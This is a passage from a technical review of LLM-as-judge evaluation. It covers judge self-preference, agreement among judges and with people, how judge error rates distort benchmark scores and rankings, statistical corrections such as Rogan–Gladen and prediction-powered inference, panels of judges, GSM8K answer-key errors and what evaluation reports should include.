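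Ho and colleagues attribute the lack of a meaningful family preference in their results to the visible reference answer. This makes sense because a judge that would have answered 25 to the notebook problem can still mark 25 wrong when the reference answer is 30. Chandak and colleagues and Lin also found no meaningful family preference in judges that had a reference. But Ho and colleagues didn't repeat their test with the reference hidden, so support for their explanation has to come from comparisons between studies.

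| Study | What guided the judge | Task | Preference after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Reference answer | Short factual answers | Almost none |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Question only | Competition maths | None in most judges |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Question only | Multiple-choice knowledge | Clear in most judges |
| Awuni and colleagues | Question and scoring rubric | Open-ended prompts | 3 to 8 points |

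Favouritism did not appear in most judges on MATH500, even without a reference answer, so a missing reference is not enough to produce it. A reference seems to prevent favouritism where it would otherwise occur, but many judges avoid it without one on problems they can check. The room a task leaves for opinion explains the results better. A reference answer leaves little, a calculation leaves some, and a request for advice leaves a great deal.

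Written criteria are a weaker safeguard. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers, and removing the scoring rubric did not change this bias much. A rubric describes what a good answer contains, but the judge still has to decide whether a given answer contains it. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly.

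The judge's family should hardly matter on GSM8K when the judge has a reference answer. It could matter on open-answer ARC, where a judge may accept a vague answer more readily from a related model, and it could matter more on CommonsenseQA. A simple test is to give the same candidate's answers to a related judge and an unrelated one, with and without the reference, and compare how many wrong answers each accepts. People would have to mark the open answers first, because the answer key omits some correct ones.

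### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

When judges from several families give the same mark, favouritism is an unlikely cause, but the judges may share mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) examined this using answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people and five model judges, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, scored the same 1,182 answers. The team calculated the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

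| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On language and made-up content, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed with people much less. The judges must have been responding consistently to something that people gave less weight, because noisy versions of a human grader could not have agreed so well with one another.

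The geometry in the title is a way of picturing this. Each grader's scores for all the answers form an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. After subtracting each grader's average, the cosine of the angle θ between two arrows is the size of their correlation r:

cos θ = |r|

The judges' scores agree closely with each other but less with the human graders' scores. Averaging the judges' scores removes each judge's individual noise and moves the result towards the judgment they share, which may differ from the human one.

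To compare judges with people fairly, Mukherjee and colleagues averaged two people's scores and measured the angle between that average and the scores of the third person and each judge. Comparing a judge with the average of all three people would make the judge look better, because an average contains less noise than one person's scores. For language quality, the angle was 64.4° for the third person and 75.4° for a typical judge. Averaging all five judges reduced it to 67.6°, and the trend suggests that adding more similar judges would not bring it below about 66.5°. On the checkable requirements, the angle was 56.4° for the person and 60.7° for a typical judge, but the average of two judges was closer than the person.

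Family doesn't explain the shared direction. On a separate set of health answers, the three pairs of judges with the most similar scores each came from different companies. Judges also rated their own family's answers almost the same as other judges did, differing by at most 0.035 standard deviations. This again shows no measurable family preference, even though the task was subjective and Awuni and colleagues would lead one to expect a preference there. The test is narrower than theirs because only two model families both wrote answers and served as judges.

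Marking a GSM8K answer is much more like checking whether a response meets a verifiable requirement than judging its language quality, so agreement among judges is more reassuring. Agreement is weaker evidence on CommonsenseQA when the judges have no reference answer, because people often disagree about the best answer and several models may make the same mistake. Adding judges won't reveal a shared mistake, so people have to mark some of the answers on which all the judges agree.

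## How judge errors change scores and rankings

A benchmark score is the share of answers that the judge accepts, so it includes the wrong answers it accepted and leaves out the right ones it rejected. Suppose the judge rejects a share r of right answers (the false rejection rate) and accepts a share a of wrong ones (the false acceptance rate). A candidate with true accuracy p then gets the score

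s = (1 − r)p + a(1 − p)

The first term counts the right answers that the judge accepts and the second counts the wrong ones. Subtracting p gives the error in the score:

s − p = a(1 − p) − rp

Weak candidates gain more from false acceptances because they give more wrong answers, and strong candidates lose more to false rejections. The two effects cancel when a candidate's true accuracy p equals a / (a + r), where a is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and r is the share of right answers it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates the scores of candidates whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates the scores of those above it.

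If the judge's error rates r and a are the same for every candidate, each extra point of true accuracy adds 1 − r − a points to the score. This shrinks the gaps between scores but keeps the candidates in the right order, as long as 1 − r − a is positive. This is how poor judges could still rank the TriviaQA candidates almost correctly. The order can be wrong when the error rates differ between candidates.

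### Working back to the true accuracy

Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

p = (s − a) / (1 − r − a)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for judges. Its denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts wrong answers at the same rate as right ones.

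The correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the inputs. A judge with r = 0.01 and a = 0.60 has a J of 0.39. If it grades a candidate whose true accuracy is 95%, a one-point error in s moves the corrected score by 2.6 points, and a one-point error in r moves it by 2.4 points. A one-point error in a moves it by only 0.13 points, because few of this candidate's answers are wrong. However, a random audit of a strong candidate estimates r much more precisely than a.

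### Two candidates in the wrong order

In an invented example, a judge accepts 60% of wrong answers from two strong candidates, A and B. It rejects 1% of A's right answers and 3% of B's, perhaps because B phrases its answers less clearly.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95% | 96% |
| False rejection rate | 1% | 3% |
| Judge's score | 97.05% | 95.52% |
| Corrected with its own false rejection rate | 95% | 96% |
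| Corrected with the average rate of 2% | 97.5% | 93.5% |

B is the better model, but the judge scores A 1.5 points higher. Correcting each model's score with its own false rejection rate puts B ahead, while correcting both with the average rate widens A's lead to four points. Applying the same correction to both scores cannot correct their order, because it divides the gap between them by a positive number. Applying B's error rates to A would also give A an impossible accuracy of 100.1%.

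Evaluators therefore have to measure a judge's error rates separately for each candidate. Kim and colleagues recommend this too, after finding that judges inflate some models' scores more than others'. When false rejection rates are as close as 1% and 3%, people would have to mark about 760 right answers from each candidate to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A judge that grades by comparing answers with its own can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 true-or-false questions right. One candidate gets 85 right, including the same 80, and shares the judge's wrong answer on the other 15. It agrees with the judge on 95 questions, so it scores 95%. A better candidate gets 95 right, including the same 80, but agrees with the judge on only 85 questions and scores 85%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*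 that this reversal always happens on two-option questions if every candidate correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right. On MMLU, which has four options, they graded ten leading models against Llama 3 70B's answers. The resulting ranking differed greatly from the correct one but was not fully reversed.

They also calculate how much agreement would guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with the true marks on 96% of answers can overstate one candidate's score by 4 points and understate another's by 4, so the ranking is guaranteed only when the true gap is more than 8 points. A and B are one point apart, so guaranteeing their order would require more than 99.5% agreement on both. This is a worst case, and many judges with lower agreement will still rank candidates correctly.

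### A wrong order on real questions

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the true marks, and one third of the questions formed the calibration set, used to measure the judge's errors. The table shows the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge.

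| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each candidate's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge rejected 25.4% of Gemma's right answers but only 1.2% of Qwen's. It accepted more than 60% of wrong answers from both. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates for Qwen made the error much larger, and the resulting interval still wrongly excluded any lead for Gemma. Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates for that model avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

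Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. With a judge this poor, the method relies mostly on the calibration questions, and Gemma probably happened to do better on those than on the rest.

Some of these apparent errors may come from the design of the test. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the key recorded only whether the final letter was right. Rejecting a correct letter because it had little reasoning behind it would therefore count as a false rejection. This could explain why a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also rejected 25.4% of Gemma 3's right biology answers, even though the two models belong to the same family. A judge that compares final answers with a reference would avoid this problem.

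The maths results show that checking for a difference in error rates isn't a complete safeguard. The two candidates were 0.3 points apart, and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them. The raw scores put Gemma 4.6 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded a tie.

### Confidence intervals and human marks

A corrected score is uncertain because the judge graded a limited number of answers and because people marked only some of them. Lee and colleagues combine both sources in an approximate variance:

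Var(p) ≈ [s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/m<sub>0</sub> + p²r(1 − r)/m<sub>1</sub>] / J²

Here n is the number of answers the judge graded, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people marked. For candidate A, with 1,000 judged answers and 100 human marks (five of them on wrong answers), the 95% margin is about 7.8 points either way. Using only the 100 human marks gives a margin of 4.3 points, so in this case the simple correction is worse than having no judge.

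Choosing which answers people mark can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues start with about ten right and ten wrong answers, estimate the two error rates, and then divide the remaining human marks between right and wrong answers. For candidate A, about one fifth of the marks should go to wrong answers, which is four times their share in a random sample. This method is practical on GSM8K but not on open-answer CommonsenseQA.

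The simple correction beats human marks alone only when the judge is accurate enough. If r and a are equal and the judge grades an unlimited number of answers, then by the formulas both must be below about 15% for a candidate at 50%, and below about 4% for one at 95%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another set, AlpacaEval.

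Tuned prediction-powered inference is usually a better choice. It starts with the human average and adjusts it using the judge:

p = h + λ(s<sub>rest</sub> − s<sub>sample</sub>)

In this formula, h is the share of the human-marked sample that people accept, s<sub>sample</sub> is the judge's score on the same answers and s<sub>rest</sub> is its score on the other answers. If the judge scores the other answers higher than the sample, the estimate rises. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the human ones and falls towards zero for a poor judge. With the best weight and a reasonably large sample, the estimate is therefore at least as precise as the human marks alone.

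In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots. Claude Opus 4 faced three other models, and the corrections used 10% of the human votes, or 41 to 49 per pairing. Over 1,000 random splits, the tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen correction's intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. In three of the six combinations of judge and pairing, intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true win rate. With fewer than 50 human votes per pairing, even the best intervals were too wide to separate the three true win rates, which ranged from 45% to 52%.

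The Rogan–Gladen correction's one remaining advantage is that it still works if the calibration answers are easier or harder than the benchmark's, provided that r and a stay the same. The prediction-powered estimate becomes biased in that case. This matters when a team reuses old human marks, but the A and B example shows that it is risky to assume r and a stay the same when the candidate changes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the two error rates into its estimate, and has a version for judges that are more reliable on some groups of answers than on others.

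### How many human marks a judge can save

If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones, and the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers, the tuned method makes each human mark worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

marks. In the earlier 1,000-answer example ρ² is about 0.25, so 100 human marks would do the work of about 130. That is a small saving for a judge with 96% agreement.

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the candidate model can at most halve the number of human marks needed. Suppose the candidate gets 95% of questions right and the judge gets 95% of its marks right. With the judge's help, each human mark is then as informative as about 1.9 human marks alone, and only in the best case, where all of the judge's errors are false rejections. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, using a judge saved more than half of the human marks only when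 a leading model graded much weaker ones. A team testing a new model that may be better than any available judge therefore can't expect to save much human marking.

The limit is less of a problem for answer matching, because a judge with the reference answer can grade questions it couldn't have answered. Suppose such a judge misgrades 1.5% of right answers and 1.5% of wrong ones. Each human mark combined with the judge's grades then gives as much information about the candidate's accuracy as about four human marks alone when that accuracy is 95%, and about 17 when it is 50%. A reference answer reduces both the judge's errors and the amount of human marking needed to correct them.

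### A judge swap that changed almost nothing

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten candidate models. Their judge, GPT-5.4, was given the question, the reference answer and the response, and it extracted the candidate's stated answer before marking it. Because GPT-5.4 was also a candidate, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the stored answers of every candidate except itself, including GPT-5.4.

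The two judges gave the same verdict on 99.6% of 437,508 answers, and no candidate's score changed by more than 0.22 points. GPT-5.4's score changed the most and was slightly higher when it graded itself. The rank correlation was 0.98. With nine candidates and no ties, this means that two adjacent candidates swapped places.

People also checked a random sample of 80 of GPT-5.4's marks and agreed with all of them. They judged it right on 113 (94.2%) of 120 hard cases, in which it had found no final answer or had disagreed with a text-pattern rule.

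About 85% of the answers were multiple choice. Even if every disagreement between the judges had been on the other 15%, they would still have agreed on about 97% of those answers. However, most of the open tasks asked for something with a standard form, such as a vulnerability score or an identifier from a public list. The regrading left out one task that asked candidates to name the group behind an attack, and the same group can have several names.

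These results are good evidence that capable judges are interchangeable when the reference is visible and only one answer is right. They may not hold for open-answer CommonsenseQA, where the judge also has to decide how to grade sensible answers that aren't in the key, and candidates may differ in how often they give such answers.

| | Candidate C | Candidate D |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the key | 60% | 66% |
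| Sensible answers that differ from the key | 30% | 15% |
| Score if the judge accepts 10% of the sensible alternatives | 63% | 67.5% |
| Score if the judge accepts 60% of them | 78% | 75% |

These invented candidates change places although neither judge misreads an answer. A high agreement figure from a multiple-choice benchmark says little about this situation.

In the cybersecurity audit, other parts of the grading process affected scores far more than the judge did. One benchmark stopped recording a response at the first line break, which came before Qwen3.6 had given its answer. Fixing this raised the model's score from 0% to 85.9%.

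### Panels of judges

Some teams have several judges vote on each answer. Voting removes mistakes that only a minority of the judges make. If three judges each misgrade 10% of answers and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But if each judge still misgrades 10%, and all three make the same mistake on 5% of answers and err independently on the rest, the majority is wrong on about 5.8%. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring the error rate below 5%.

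*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with only a small effective number of votes. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough size for the loss. With k judges and an average correlation of c between their errors, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

At the average correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues found, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five.

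Voting can also make results worse. If each judge accepts 75% of wrong answers, the majority of three independent judges accepts 84%, because most of the panel is usually wrong. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a study that found judges with this weakness. AICET researchers had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge all the feedback. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also rejected the most valid feedback (16.2%).

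The team then compared ways of estimating how much of each model's feedback was valid.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Before combining judges | 17.6% |
| Majority vote | 14.8% |
| Minority veto (reject if at least 4 of the 14 judges object) | 2.8% |
| Correction using each judge's measured error rates | 1.2% |

The veto works because the judges rarely object to valid feedback. If each judge independently objected to 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback, at least four judges would object to about 48% of the invalid feedback and 0.2% of the valid feedback. A majority would object to about 1% of the invalid feedback. Real judges make some of the same errors, so these figures are only illustrative. The veto was also less affected by missing marks, which mattered because 9.7% of the judges' outputs were malformed or absent.

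The correction in the last row required people to spend about 200 hours marking feedback from five models. It assumes that a judge's error rates on those five also apply to a new model. That seems to have worked here, but people had marked feedback from only six models, so the correction could be tested on only one model at a time. Judging feedback on a program is also much more open-ended than comparing a number with a reference, so the 25% catch rate should not be applied to answer matching on GSM8K. The four-judge threshold may not suit another task either, and a strict panel with a veto could reject many right answers.

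*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested how well human marking protects against errors that a whole panel of judges shares. It simulated a failure in which all the judges' signals pointed the wrong way on about 8% of items. The estimates remained valid because people marked a random selection of items, whatever the judges had decided. Poorer judges only increased the number of human marks needed for a precise result.

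### Errors in the GSM8K key

A perfect judge would still give wrong scores if the answer key were wrong. The table compares judge errors with the flaws that *KisMATH* counted in 1,000 GSM8K problems, for a hypothetical candidate that actually answers 980 of those problems correctly.

| Source of error | Effect on the score, in points |
|---|---|
| 11 wrong reference answers, if the candidate gives the true answer each time | −1.1 |
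| 9 ambiguous problems, if the candidate reads each one differently from the key | −0.9 |
| Judge with the reference that misgrades 0.04% of answers | 0.04 at most, in either direction |
| Judge without the reference, r = 1% and a = 60% | +0.2 |
| Judge without the reference, r = 3% and a = 60% | −1.7 |

The 0.04% is the disagreement rate from *KCSAT-ML* for clearly stated whole numbers. For such answers, the answer key causes far more error than the judge. When the judge has no reference answer, its errors can be as large as the key's. They can also nearly cancel out, so an accurate score does not show that the judge is accurate.

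Vendrow and colleagues corrected or removed flawed questions from fifteen benchmarks to produce "platinum" versions, including GSM8K-Platinum for grade-school maths. They removed 26 of the 300 questions in their GSM8K sample. At that rate, cleaning the full test set would remove about 115 of its 1,319 problems.

Errors in the answer key are less likely than judge errors to favour one strong candidate over another, because every candidate that gives the true answer loses the same points. But they can still hide real differences between candidates. Suppose two candidates each score 98% on 1,000 problems, 20 of which are flawed. The first loses 20 points, all on flawed problems. The second loses only 5 on flawed problems, perhaps because it saw some of the published answers during training and repeats them, and another 15 through its own mistakes. With the flawed problems removed, the first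 scores 100% and the second 98.5%. The leading models that Vendrow and colleagues tested still failed some elementary word problems after the data was cleaned, so even simple maths can reveal differences between models once the errors are removed.

Correcting for judge error doesn't remove errors in the answer key. If a team measures r and a against the original key, the correction recovers the score under that key. A team that wants the true accuracy on GSM8K should therefore start with the cleaned set.

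### What to report about the judge

Only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers include any statistics, according to a survey that Arawjo cites. Fiedler proposes a checklist of what to report with judge-based scores: whether the score is raw or corrected, the correction method, the number of marked answers it used, whether those answers came from the same candidate, and r and a with confidence intervals. Reports that compare two candidates should also include the difference in the judge's J and an interval for the gap, calculated from both candidates' answers to the same questions.

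The full judge prompt, including any worked examples, belongs in the report too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers about videos fixed and changed only the share of "yes" marks among the examples shown to the judge. Weighting the examples towards "yes" raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, without improving agreement with people. An equally strong weighting towards "no" had no such effect. The study recommends balancing the examples, repeating the grading with at least four different selections of examples and reporting the spread.

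Reports should also explain how they counted answers that the grader couldn't read. In the cybersecurity audit, Gemma 4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions on one task, and both were right. Its score was 100% if the unreadable answers were left out and 0.2% if they were counted as wrong.

For candidate A, graded on 1,000 open-answer questions, an adequate report might contain the following invented entries.

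| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, date of grading and temperature |
| Input to the judge | Question and full response, no reference answer |
| Prompt | Printed in full, no worked examples |
| Answer key used for the human marks | Version number, with a list of corrections |
| Unreadable answers | 4, counted as wrong |
| Human marks | 500 of candidate A's answers, drawn at random (475 right, 25 wrong) |
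| False rejection rate | 5 of 475, or 1.1% (95% interval 0.5% to 2.4%) |
| False acceptance rate | 15 of 25, or 60% (95% interval 41% to 77%) |
| Raw score | 97.0% |
| Corrected score | 95.0%, plus or minus 1.8 points, by tuned prediction-powered inference |

Readers could see from these entries that a one-point lead over another candidate isn't established. Publishing the candidates' full responses as well would let other teams regrade them with a different judge or a corrected answer key, without running the candidates again.
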